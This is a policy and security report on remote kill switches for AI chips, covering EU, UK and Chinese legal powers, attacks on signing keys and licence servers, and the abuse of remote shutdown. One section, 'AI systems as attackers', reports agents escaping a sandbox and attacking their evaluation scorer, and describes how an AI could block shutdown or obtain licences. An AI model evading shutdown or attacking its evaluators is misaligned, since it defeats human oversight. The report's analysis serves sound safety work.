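The power has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. The recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* treats these requests as a way to enforce the law, and gives providers procedural rights in return. The Commission's AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a measure. This dialogue could settle the matter without a withdrawal, but it would take time.

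The Commission's power under Article 93 applies to providers of models, not to suppliers of chips or software libraries. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* defines making something available on the market as supplying an AI system or a general-purpose model for distribution or use in the EU. Nvidia supplies neither when it sells a processor, and the maintainers of PyTorch supply tools for building models. The Commission therefore could not use Article 93 to make either of them publish a disabling update.

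Withdrawing a hosted model might work much as it did with Fable 5. But Article 93 concerns the European market, so the provider could keep serving customers elsewhere. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, Article 93 would do little about weights people had already downloaded or a model still in training.

National authorities have a related power over high-risk AI systems, which the Act regulates more strictly because of their uses. According to the European Commission's *Article 83* page, if a provider has not completed formalities such as registration or technical documentation and does not correct the problem, authorities can restrict, prohibit, recall or withdraw the system. This power too applies to AI systems, not to the chips they run on.

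### Secret notices in the United Kingdom

British law can require a company to build a capability before anyone orders its use. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the government can issue a technical capability notice to a communications operator. The notice obliges the operator to be able to help intercept communications, obtain communications data, or interfere with devices to get information. Computer Weekly's *Apple's appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal* explains that a notice does not by itself authorise surveillance. The minister must be satisfied that the notice is necessary and proportionate.

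A notice can require a company to remove encryption it has applied, but it would be poorly suited to disabling AI chips, because the Act is meant to give investigators access to information and a disabled chip gives them none. A cloud company might count as a communications operator for some of its services, but a chip maker could argue strongly that it is not one. Parliament would probably have to pass a new law to authorise updates that disable chips.

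Notices are also secret. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* describes gagging orders that forbid recipients to disclose the notices. A disabling update would be hard to keep secret once it took effect, because owners would notice that their chips had stopped. A dormant kill switch, which a maker might add to firmware long before anybody used it, could be kept secret. Owners would then install the switch without knowing it, and might become more suspicious of all updates if they found out.

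Apple's dispute with the British government shows what can happen when a government secretly orders a change to a product. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gave Apple a notice in January 2025, and news of it soon leaked. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts iCloud backups so that Apple cannot read them. Computer Weekly reported that a later tribunal document suggests the notice covered iCloud data more widely. The document rests on "assumed facts", which let a court hear legal arguments in public without the government confirming what it ordered.

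A few weeks after the leak, Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users and gave existing users time to turn it off, instead of building the access that the government reportedly wanted for users anywhere in the world. A chip maker ordered to add a kill switch might similarly stop selling the affected chips in Britain. That would limit future supply but would not disable the chips that British companies already had.

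Apple challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The tribunal held a secret hearing in March 2025 but then rejected the government's claim that revealing even the bare details of the case would damage national security, according to 11KBW's *Julian Milford KC and Raphael Hogarth act for Apple* (2025).

Foreign pressure seems to have narrowed the demand. Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption* reports that the United States announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But on 1 October the Financial Times reported a second notice, limited to British users, according to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first challenge that month because circumstances had changed. A lecturer quoted in Computer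 Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* thought the two sides might have reached an arrangement because they had agreed to end the case.

If they did reach one, it did not last. Liberty (2026), a British civil-rights group, reported on 4 August 2026 that the tribunal had announced a second complaint from Apple. The company and the government were still in dispute nineteen months after the first notice, which is too long for an authority that wants to disable a million chips within a week.

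### China's summons over the H20

The Chinese government has treated a possible foreign kill switch as a security problem. According to Fortune (2025), China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over concerns that its H20 chip could be tracked and turned off remotely. The H20 is a less advanced AI chip that Nvidia sold to China. The regulator told the company to explain the alleged risks and submit supporting documents. Nvidia denied that the chip had any such back door.

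The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cites "relevant provisions" of the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. The regulator used this one to demand information, so it is not evidence that the H20 had a shut-off function.

The timing of the summons suggests a link to the debate in Washington. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) mentions American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips. The Chip Security Act was still a bill at the time, so even a proposal can apparently make a foreign government suspicious of chips already on sale.

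Within two weeks, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) cited unnamed people who said that Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies over the previous few weeks, discouraging them from using the H20. The guidance against using it was strongest for government and national security work. The notices came after the Trump administration reversed an effective ban on selling the chip to China.

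The guidance may reflect a real fear of remote shutdown, because a government would worry most about its own systems. It may also reflect a wish to help Chinese chip makers, who faced more competition once the H20 returned. The notices discouraged use of the chip but did not ban it, and some may have gone out before the summons. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how many sales a chip maker would lose if its chips actually had a kill switch, though it suggests that buyers' governments would not ignore one.

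### An American order to disable chips abroad

Suppose the US Commerce Department orders Nvidia to disable 10,000 of its chips in a Frankfurt data centre and 10,000 H20s in Shanghai. Nvidia is American, so it would face penalties at home if it refused. The data-centre operators could choose not to install the update, and the law in each place would support them to different degrees.

| | Frankfurt | Shanghai |
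|---|---|---|
| May the operator install the update? | Yes, but the Cyber Resilience Act does not require it to | Not once China designates the order as improper, unless the operator gets an exemption |
| What could the owner do? | Rely on its contract and complain to the authorities | Sue whoever carries out or assists with the order |
| What could the authorities do? | Require Nvidia to correct the product or withdraw it from sale, and fine it | Forbid compliance, freeze assets and restrict trade |
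| Main weakness | The main duties start in December 2027 | The ban requires a formal decision first |

Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* describes the Blocking Statute of 1996, which the EU adopted to counter American sanctions. The statute covers only the foreign laws on its list, which mostly concern Cuba and Iran, so the EU would have to add the American chip rules before an owner in Frankfurt could use it to resist the order. Until then, the owner's best arguments would come from its contract and the Cyber Resilience Act.

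Those arguments would be weaker if an American cloud company ran the Frankfurt chips. The company could end a customer's rental through its control plane without changing the product Nvidia sold. The Cyber Resilience Act leaves most cloud services to another EU law, so the customer could not rely on the Act's protections for hardware.

China now has a law for conflicts over whether a foreign state can regulate conduct outside its borders. Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) announced the law, Decree 835, on 13 April 2026, and it took effect at once. Chinese officials can designate a foreign measure as improper after considering whether it violates international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection to the conduct, and whether it harms Chinese interests. The United States could claim a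 connection through the chip's American designer, and China could answer that a Chinese company owns the chip and uses it in Shanghai.

After a designation, no person or organisation may carry out the measure or help carry it out. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* lists frozen assets, fines and bans on trade or investment among the possible consequences for foreign companies that take part. Nvidia's staff in China could face entry or residence restrictions. An affected Chinese owner could ask a court to stop the infringement and award compensation.

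Nvidia might not be able to defend itself in China by citing the American order. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* warns that a foreign company may be unable to use this kind of legal obligation to justify suspending an existing relationship with a Chinese customer. The firm advises companies to consider the regulations when they change after-sales support and maintenance, which would presumably include firmware updates.

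Under a second measure, Decree 834, foreign entities that disrupt supplies to Chinese companies can face investigation and countermeasures such as trade restrictions, according to Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026). The decree might apply if Nvidia stopped providing updates or licences that its Chinese customers needed, even if it never sent a disabling command.

On 2 May 2026, China's commerce ministry used an earlier set of blocking rules to forbid Chinese citizens and organisations from complying with American sanctions on five Chinese companies accused of buying Iranian oil. The order shows that China is willing to forbid compliance, but it concerned trade and finance. Decree 835 defers to other Chinese laws that have different rules on export control or data security, so lawyers could disagree about which rules applied to a chip.

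The threat of penalties matters more to a company with more to lose in China. A chip maker with factories, staff and large sales there would have good reason to resist Washington, while one that American export rules had already shut out of most of the market would have less reason. Chinese authorities can control the operator in Shanghai more easily than the chip maker, and under the command design the operator can keep the chips running just by refusing.

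If the chips needed expiring licences that only an American regulator could sign, the operator could not keep them running past expiry by refusing to comply. Chinese officials could punish Nvidia, and a court could award the owner its lost rent, but neither could produce a valid licence without the signing key.

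## Attacks and accidents that a disabling mechanism makes possible

A key that can stop a million AI chips, or keep them running, would be well worth stealing. How a thief could use it depends on whether the chips obey orders to stop or need permission to continue.

### What an attacker gains from each key

| Event | Command design | Renewal design |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the authority's key | The thief can order chips to stop | The thief can issue licences, so chips run without permission |
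| An attacker destroys every copy of the authority's key | Chips keep running, and the authority can no longer stop them | Every chip stops once its licences run out |
| An attacker blocks the authority's messages | Chips keep running | Chips stop once their licences run out |
| A thief copies the maker's firmware key | The thief can sign firmware that stops chips or frees them | The thief can sign firmware that stops chips or frees them |

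A thief with the command key would still have to get orders to the chips, often through networks guarded by the chips' operators. The theft would become obvious as soon as chips stopped working. Forged licences are easier to deliver, because owners who want them will load them themselves, even on machines with no network connection. The authority might not notice for years, since people using smuggled chips have no reason to report that they still work.

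A stolen licence key is also hard to replace. Under Petrie's firmware design, the maker could release firmware with a new public key, but owners who used forged licences would decline the update. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the public key is part of the chip's circuitry, so forged licences would work for the rest of the chip's life.

Destroying the licence key could do even more damage. *Embedded Off-Switches* warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would be permanently disabled. Losing a million chips would cost about $30 billion at the earlier prices. A hostile state could attempt this without risking its own chips if they had no licence check.

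A stolen copy of the maker's firmware key is dangerous in both designs because the firmware normally decides whose orders or licences a chip accepts. The thief could sign firmware that ignores the authority, obeys the thief instead, or never lets the chip start, and secure boot would accept it. Firmware could not override a licence check built into the circuitry, but malicious firmware could still stop such a chip from working.

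Thieves who stole a firmware key could immediately free their own chips from the disabling mechanism. To disable other people's chips, they would also need a way to install the firmware on their owners' machines.

### Signing keys, build systems and update servers

Nvidia has already lost some of its signing secrets. It discovered an intrusion on 23 February 2022 and later confirmed that the attacker had taken employee credentials and proprietary information, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2022). A group called Lapsus$ claimed responsibility. Bloomberg Law's *Lapsus$ Hackers’ Corporate Exploits Draw US Cyber Board Scrutiny* (2023) describes the group as a loosely organised collective that included teenagers, so the theft did not require the resources of a national intelligence agency.

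The group published two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign drivers. They had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* explains that Windows still accepted the older one because Microsoft had made an exception in 2015 to keep old devices working. Criminals soon used it to pass off malware as genuine Nvidia code. Microsoft could revoke the certificates, but that might also block some of Nvidia's older, legitimate drivers.

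Sims's *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm* reports that Lapsus$ threatened to publish a way around the cryptocurrency-mining limits on Nvidia's chips unless the company released a firmware update that removed them. TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* adds that the group also wanted Nvidia to make its drivers open source. A licence check on expensive AI chips would attract much richer attackers than a mining limit on gaming cards did. However, these accounts mention driver certificates but not the key that signs GPU firmware, which Nvidia may protect much better.

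An attacker can get the maker to sign a malicious file, without stealing a key, by breaking into the build system, the computers that turn source code into a finished release. Russian intelligence officers did this to SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software manages computer networks. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, dates the first intrusion to January 2019 or earlier. From February 2020 the intruders added malicious code to a file in Orion's updates, which customers could download from late March to early June.

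SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tampered update but the intruders compromised fewer than 100. An American official counted nine federal agencies among the victims. A security firm first found evidence of the campaign in November 2020, about eight months after the first tampered release. The Russian intruders were mainly spying, though GAO notes that their access would have allowed far more destructive operations.

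A disabling mechanism would make it easier for an intruder who can alter a chip's firmware to shut chips down. Without one, the intruder would have to write code that halts a chip and test it in secret. Licensing firmware already contains code that does this, which the maker has tested, and a small change to the licence check could make every chip reject genuine licences. Reviewers might miss a small change more easily than a whole malicious program.

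Attackers can also take over the delivery of updates. Lawfare describes how the hackers behind NotPetya, a destructive program released on 27 June 2017, did this with M.E.Doc, Ukrainian accounting software for filing taxes. When computers tried to update M.E.Doc, the hackers redirected them to their own server in France. NotPetya then spread to connected networks and encrypted machines in a way that even the hackers could not have reversed.

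The NotPetya attack began in Ukraine but reached hundreds of organisations worldwide, and the White House put the damage at more than $10 billion, according to EuRepoC's *MACI NotPetya* (2023). SecurityWeek reports that the Danish shipping company Maersk reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days. Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost critical systems such as those for surgery and radiology for about a week, and administrative systems for almost a month, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*.

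Secure boot would stop the simplest version of this attack on chips, because a false server's firmware would lack a valid signature. But an attacker who controls a licence server could still do harm by withholding licences. Maersk's recovery method would not work either, because reinstalling a server's software does not give the chips in it new licences.

### Management systems

The incident most like the misuse of a kill switch took place on 24 February 2022, almost exactly when Russian troops invaded Ukraine. Attackers used a misconfigured remote-access device to enter the management network of KA-SAT, a satellite internet service owned by the American company Viasat. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that they then sent many home modems, all at once, legitimate management commands that overwrote data the modems needed to connect.

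Tens of thousands of modems dropped off the network. Viasat found no evidence that the attackers had altered its firmware or used its normal update process. They didn't need to do either, because the management network could already change the modems' memory.

Viasat worked out what had happened to the modems' memory within 36 hours, according to DEF CON's *Defending KA-SAT*, although other attacks on the network continued for many weeks. Repairing the damage took much longer. A factory reset could fully restore a modem, and over-the-air updates repaired some, but Viasat judged that replacement was often faster and had shipped nearly 30,000 modems to distributors by the end of March.

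The attack also cut off the German manufacturer Enercon's remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines, with a total capacity of more than ten gigawatts. Technicians had to replace hardware at the wind farms or switch the farms to mobile-phone connections. Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online* reports that Enercon had reconnected over 95% of the turbines by 19 April, nearly eight weeks after the attack.

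In a larger attack between 25 and 27 October 2023, unidentified attackers permanently disabled more than 600,000 home and small-office routers in the United States, all supplied by one internet provider. The routers could not be repaired remotely and all had to be replaced, according to The Hacker News (2024), which cites research by the telecommunications company Lumen. Users name the provider as Windstream in Security Boulevard's *‘Pumpkin Eclipse’* (2024). The attackers may have used an unknown flaw, or weak passwords and an administration page that outsiders could reach.

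Replacing 600,000 H100s would cost $18 billion at $30,000 each, far more than replacing the same number of cheap routers, and factories would need time to make them. An authority that wants only a temporary halt should therefore choose a mechanism that cannot damage the chips, even if someone else gains control of it.

Data centres have a similar weak point in their management controllers, the small computers that can switch a server off or install firmware on it. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in controller software made by AMI that let an attacker bypass the login remotely. Eclypsium says manufacturers including Fujitsu, Gigabyte and Supermicro use the software. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* gives the flaw the highest severity score, 10 out of 10, and notes that a controller has full access to the server but is outside the operating system's control.

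AMI issued a fix that March. By then researchers had found more than 1,000 exposed servers online, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA Confirms Active Exploitation of Critical AMI MegaRAC BMC Vulnerability*. On 25 June, CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. It was the first management-controller flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. NIST's official record of the flaw, *CVE-2024-54085*, advises users to stop using the product if they cannot protect it. The number of servers that attackers broke into is not public.

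An attacker who takes over these controllers can turn servers off even without a special disabling mechanism, but an administrator who regains control can turn them back on. A lasting shutdown would require disabling firmware that the chips accept. Someone with both the maker's firmware key and access to the controllers could produce that firmware and install it without asking the operators.

### People with access

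An insider may already have the access that an outsider would have to steal. Petrie warns that an engineer at a chip company could alter the firmware before release. A licensing official could approve a friend's smuggled chips, or add the serial numbers of a competitor's chips to the list of missing ones. The competitor would then lose its licences even though no keys had been stolen or signatures forged. An outsider with an official's password could do the same, and the data stolen from Nvidia included employee credentials.

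Volunteer software projects have fewer insiders, but each may have more power. The maintainer of the colors package sabotaged it without needing anyone's approval, and a thief with a maintainer's password could do the same. Complete lock files would protect laboratories in both cases.

Petrie's plan to let chip makers distribute licences from their existing servers would save the regulator work, but it would also make those servers a target for anyone wanting to interrupt licensing. The Viasat attack included a flood of traffic that made it hard for many modems to stay online. A similar flood could keep owners from reaching the licence servers, though under the firmware design they could use email instead.

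### A faulty update

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally caused the largest recent shutdown of computers by a single update. Microsoft estimated that the faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many machines could not stay on long enough to download a repair, so technicians had to fix them by hand.

A fault that disabled a million AI chips would affect far fewer devices, but at the rental price given earlier, it would cost their owners $60 million a day. Repairs might be faster than they were for office computers, since the chips are in far fewer places. But if the fault prevented the chips from loading new firmware, technicians would have to work on the hardware directly.

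CrowdStrike's update spread quickly because customers had set their machines to accept such updates automatically. A law requiring data-centre operators to install updates within days would leave them little time for the testing that now protects them against faulty ones. It would also help an attacker who had tampered with an update, because operators would break the law by delaying installation.

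Licence checks built into circuits carry a different risk, since no update can repair them. *Embedded Off-Switches* acknowledges that flaws in its security blocks could stop lawful chips, but expects makers to prevent this with the same techniques they use for other circuits. The blocks would have to be extremely reliable, though. Suppose each chip has 10,000 blocks and a single failed block stops the chip. If one block in a million fails within five years, about 1% of chips would stop in that time.

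One of the paper's defences might also cause accidents. Attackers sometimes disturb a chip's power supply to make it skip a security check, so the paper suggests detectors that cancel the chip's remaining allowance when they detect such an attempt. If an ordinary power fault triggered these detectors, thousands of chips on the same supply could stop together.

### When the authority cannot be reached

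The attack on Viasat cut Enercon's wind turbines off from the company's service centre, but they kept generating electricity in automatic mode, as Evwind reports. This shows the advantage of a fail-open system, which keeps running when it loses its connection. If each turbine had needed a signed permission every week, the attack would have stopped the turbines as well as the monitoring.

Chips with expiring licences stop working if they can't renew them, so the length of a licence determines how much harm an interruption to the licence service does. The table is based on the assumption that renewal dates are evenly spread, chips have no spare licences, and they start again as soon as the service returns.

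| Licence length | After a one-day failure | After a seven-day failure |
|---|---|---|
| 6.8 days | 147,000 chips stopped, $4.4 million in lost rent | All chips stopped, $216 million |
| 18.25 days | 55,000 chips stopped, $1.6 million | 384,000 chips stopped, $81 million |

The chip time lost grows faster than the length of an interruption, because more chips stop each day and those that have already stopped stay idle. With 18.25-day licences, an interruption that lasts seven times as long loses 49 times as much chip time.

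A grace period, during which a chip keeps working after its licence expires, would prevent most of this harm. With seven days of grace, no chip would stop during a seven-day failure. But an isolated chip cannot distinguish a failure of the licence service from the authority's refusal to renew, so the grace period would also delay a deliberate halt by a week. With 6.8-day licences, the last chip would stop after 13.8 days.

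The authority could give longer grace periods only to users whose work must not stop, such as hospitals. That would protect patients from accidents and attacks without delaying a halt at AI laboratories. It would also give smugglers a reason to pose as hospitals, so somebody would have to check applications for the longer periods.

Grace periods, which let a chip run for a time without a licence, might not help after a power cut. In the circuit-based design, a chip needs fresh licences after every restart. If the chip could run for a week without a licence after each restart, an owner could restart it every week and never need one. A data centre that lost power while the licence service was down would therefore have to wait for the service to return.

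*Embedded Off-Switches* proposes using satellite links or physically transporting storage devices as emergency alternatives. At 160 kilobytes per chip, the requests from a million chips would fit on a 160-gigabyte drive, but couriers would still have to reach every affected data centre and then return with the licences.

### AI systems as attackers

An AI system may have a reason to interfere with a kill switch even if it has no fear of being turned off, because almost any task fails if the system stops before finishing it. A capable system that pursues only its task would therefore treat a shutdown as an obstacle. Developers can train a system to accept being stopped, but it is hard to be sure that it will do so in every situation.

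In July 2026, two of OpenAI's most advanced models escaped an isolated research environment and autonomously broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. These agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their evaluation was scored.

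This incident is good evidence that AI systems can break into a real company's computers without anybody asking them to. It is weaker evidence that they would attack a kill switch, because the agents were targeting a scorer rather than trying to prevent a shutdown. Hugging Face is also a public website, and a sensible authority would guard its signing keys much more closely. But the agents did attack part of the system that people were using to assess them, which is uncomfortably similar to attacking the part that can stop them.

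An AI system trying to avoid being shut down might block shutdown commands just by changing a network setting. Expiring licences would be harder to defeat, because the system would have to keep obtaining valid ones to continue running on licensed chips. To do that, it would need to steal a key, break into the licence service or deceive an official.

The renewal design is more vulnerable if the system runs on chips that need no licence, such as older or smuggled ones. The system could then attack the licence service without shutting itself down, while law-abiding users, possibly including the security teams trying to contain it, would lose their computing.

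### Dividing the key among five holders

Threshold signing is the main defence against theft of the authority's key. Suppose five organisations each hold one key, and any three can sign together. Each key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, and a 5% chance of being unavailable whenever the group needs a signature, perhaps because of a power cut or a broken machine.

If these risks are independent, the chance that thieves get at least three keys in a year is

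10 × 0.02<sup>3</sup> × 0.98<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.02<sup>4</sup> × 0.98 + 0.02<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.008%.

The first term covers the ten ways to choose exactly three stolen keys from five, and the other two cover four and five thefts. The holders cannot sign if at least three keys are unavailable, and the same formula with 5% in place of 2% gives about 0.12%. The number of keys required makes a large difference:

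| Keys required | Chance of misuse in a year | Chance that the holders cannot sign when needed |
|---|---|---|
| One key, with no copies | 2% | 5% |
| Any 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 0.00003% |
| Any 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.003% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.12% |
| Any 4 of 5 | 0.00008% | 2.3% |
| All 5 | 0.0000003% | 23% |

Accepting any one of five keys is equivalent to keeping five copies of the same key in different places. *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends such backups in case an attacker tries to destroy the key, but an attacker could also steal any of the copies. Requiring any three of five keys protects against both theft and destruction much better than using a single key.

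A failure to sign leaves the authority unable to stop a dangerous chip under the command design, but may stop lawful chips under the renewal design, which also needs signatures far more often. With weekly renewals, a 0.12% risk of failure each time gives a 5.8% chance of at least one failed round in a year. Petrie's two-thirds rule would require four of the five to sign, raising that chance to about 70%. Most failures might last only hours, in which case a short grace period would cover them.

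These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the keys are exposed or become unavailable independently of one another. If all five holders stored their keys in the same type of device, and an attacker had a 1% chance each year of finding a flaw that exposed all five, the risk of misuse would rise from 0.008% to about 1%, a roughly 130-fold increase. If a faulty update to the shared software also had a 1% chance of making all five keys unavailable at once, the risk of failing to sign would rise from 0.12% to 1.1%.

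Using different products reduces the problem. If two holders use one product, two use another and the fifth uses a third product, a flaw in one product alone cannot expose enough keys. With a 1% chance of a serious flaw in each of the two shared products, the risk of misuse falls to about 0.13%. This is still much higher than 0.008%. Suppliers that look separate may also rely on the same software library.

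Requiring several keys to sign an update also wouldn't stop an attack like the one on SolarWinds if every holder signed whatever file the maker supplied. Each holder would need to separately build the firmware from source code and check that the hashes matched. The maker would have to give its confidential source code to five organisations, any of which might leak it.

### Two billion licences a day

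*Embedded Off-Switches* implies a rate of licensing too high for the key holders to review each licence, even with 1,000 security blocks per chip instead of 10,000. At two licences a day for each block, a million such chips would need 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. If three of five key holders had to sign each licence, together they would have to produce about 69,000 partial signatures a second. The firmware design would need only 1.7 licences a second for the same number of chips, because each chip needs one licence every 6.8 days.

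A chip maker that signs firmware a few times a year can keep the signing key offline in a safe, but a key that signs licences constantly has to be in machines that sign automatically. *Embedded Off-Switches* recommends hardware security modules, devices that sign files without revealing the key. An intruder might not be able to copy the key from the module, but could still get the module to sign false requests.

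In practice, the key holders would approve a list of chips and some rules, and their machines would issue the licences. Someone who secretly changed the list could get genuine licences without stealing any keys. To prevent this, the holders would need to keep separate copies of the list and compare them, which would slow even routine corrections.

### Separate batches, public logs and staged releases

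Giving each batch of chips its own key limits the damage from a theft. If the million chips are split into 20 batches of 50,000, a thief who gets one key can license only 50,000 chips. But if each of the 20 keys has an independent 2% risk of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft in a year rises from 2% to 33%, while the average number of chips affected per year stays at 20,000. Separate keys make small failures more frequent but a total failure much less likely. Keeping all 20 keys in one building would remove most of that benefit.

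A public log would help expose misuse of a signing key. The maker or authority would publish the hash of every file it signed, in a list that nobody could alter unnoticed. Operators would know to reject any signed update missing from the log. A hash would not reveal what an update did, so the authority could log a disabling update without warning its targets.

Logging would work less well for licences. At 100 bytes per entry, 2 billion licences a day would take up 200 gigabytes. More importantly, a smuggler who loads a forged licence will not check the log, so the chip would have to verify a signed proof that the licence was logged. The log would then be another service whose failure could stop every chip, and the key used to sign the proofs would also need protection.

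Staged release limits the damage from a faulty update. The authority might send an update to 1% of the million chips for a day, then to 10% for two days, and then to the rest. A fault that appeared on the first day would affect 10,000 chips. A disabling update is unusually hard to test this way, because the chips are supposed to stop working. The engineers would have to check that chips not covered by the order kept working, and that the stopped ones could restart when the authority wanted them to.

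Deliberate sabotage could pass through these stages unnoticed. The malicious code in SolarWinds' updates stayed dormant for about two weeks after installation, and the whole trial here lasts three days. A month-long trial would be more likely to catch similar code, but an authority that wanted a million chips stopped within a week could not wait that long. The authority could keep an emergency procedure that skipped the stages, but then a mistake, or an attacker who triggered the procedure, could reach every chip at once.

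## Abuse by those who hold the switch, and limits on their power

A kill switch can do harm even if no one steals its key, because the government, maker or provider that lawfully holds it may use it for a bad reason, against the wrong people, or to win a commercial dispute. No one is known to have remotely disabled AI chips in a data centre, so the best evidence comes from other machines that depend on a distant company.

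### Harvesters, solar inverters and satellite terminals

| Case | Who held the kill switch | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Farm machinery from Melitopol, spring 2022 | The dealer or the manufacturers; accounts differ | Stolen harvesters would not start in Chechnya |
| Deye solar inverters, November 2024 | Deye, through a check built into the devices | Some American homeowners' inverters stopped working |
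| Starlink terminals in Myanmar, October 2025 | SpaceX, which runs the service | More than 2,500 terminals lost their connection |

Russian troops who occupied the Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 machines, worth nearly $5 million, from Agrotek, a John Deere dealer. According to a CNN report carried by CTV News, they moved some of the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya and then could not start the harvesters. CNN relied on one unnamed contact, but DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022) reports that Vaderstad, a Swedish firm whose machines were also stolen, said a remote lock had stopped them from working.

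It is unclear who sent the command. Farm Equipment, a trade magazine, credits Agrotek, while The Drive's *John Deere Tractors Stolen by Russia in Ukraine Remotely Disabled* notes that the reports do not name anyone. The lock may not have lasted, because CNN's contact said the thieves had found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass it.

Deye makes inverters, which convert the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that houses use. In November 2024 some of its inverters in the United States stopped working and displayed a message telling their owners to contact a dealer. According to heise online's *Photovoltaics*, Deye denied controlling them remotely and said that its inverters regularly check whether they are authorised. It also said that its contracts forbid distributors to sell models in the United States that lack an American safety certificate, and that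 the message had appeared on only a few devices, all in the United States. But BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* describes a photograph of a message that also listed Britain and Pakistan.

Deye was in effect saying that it had used the renewal design, not the command design. The distinction made little difference to the homeowners, who were not parties to the contracts that the check enforced. Safety may not have been the only motive. EG4 Electronics (2024), a competitor, reported that the messages mentioned exclusivity agreements, which suggests that the check also protected a distributor's sales territory. Sol-Ark, the American company named in the messages, said it had no control over what Deye did.

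The Starlink case involved criminal compounds in Myanmar whose workers defraud people online. After Thailand cut its cross-border connections to several of these areas in February 2025, the gangs relied more on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service. Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* cites a count of 2,492 Starlink connections at eight major compounds that April, more than double the number a year earlier. SpaceX was slow to respond. Lawfare cites a report that an American district attorney and a Thai politician had both asked the company to cut off particular compounds, without result.

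In October Myanmar's army seized 30 satellite internet terminals in a raid, and SpaceX then announced that it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres. The Stimson Center reports that the company missed some terminals in two compounds. SpaceX may also have cut off people who had nothing to do with fraud, since its announcement describes the disabled terminals only as being near the suspected centres. Doctors, journalists and aid workers in Myanmar depend on satellite internet, and 80 of the country's 330 cities have no conventional service.

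The holder of a kill switch is free to choose its targets when almost everybody breaks the rule it enforces. Starlink has no licence to operate in Myanmar, according to Slashdot's *SpaceX Disables 2,500 Starlink Terminals Allegedly Used By Asian Scam Centers*, so SpaceX could have justified disabling a doctor's terminal on the same grounds as a gang's.

Two of the three shutdowns were easy to approve of. Few people outside Russia had reason to defend looters, and The Record's *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds* reports that anti-trafficking campaigners had criticised SpaceX for months for not acting. Deye's shutdown was harder to approve of because its customers had paid for their inverters.

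In all three cases, though, a company remotely stopped a machine, either directly or through a rule it had written, because it did not approve of the person using it. The electronics in a harvester can lock out a farmer who is disputing a bill with the dealer just as they can lock out a looter. DW reports that some critics of John Deere had already warned that the company could disable vehicles for any reason.

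### The case against a kill switch

Nvidia's August 2025 statement opposes controls that could disable a GPU without its user's knowledge and consent. It argues mainly on engineering grounds that a kill switch deliberately creates a single point of failure, while secure systems use several layers of protection so that one failure cannot bring down the whole system. When researchers found the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, governments and companies hurried to remove them. Nvidia argues that the law should continue to require companies to fix weaknesses and should not require them to add new ones.

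In its statement, Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993, as a historical example. The chip encrypted communications, but the government kept a way to decrypt them through an arrangement called key escrow. Researchers found serious flaws, and the government eventually abandoned the project. Nvidia concludes that the mere existence of government access damaged people's confidence in the technology.

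Nvidia also compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, in case the dealer decides the owner shouldn't be driving. The company makes an exception for features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because they are optional and the user controls them.

The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, objected to the RAND and CNAS proposals in 2024. In *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, Castro argued that the mechanisms would raise the cost of American chips without benefiting customers, and that foreign buyers would worry that the US government could shut down their computing. Castro pointed out that American officials had raised the same worry about Chinese-made port cranes and connected cars, and predicted that even close allies would find such chips hard to accept.

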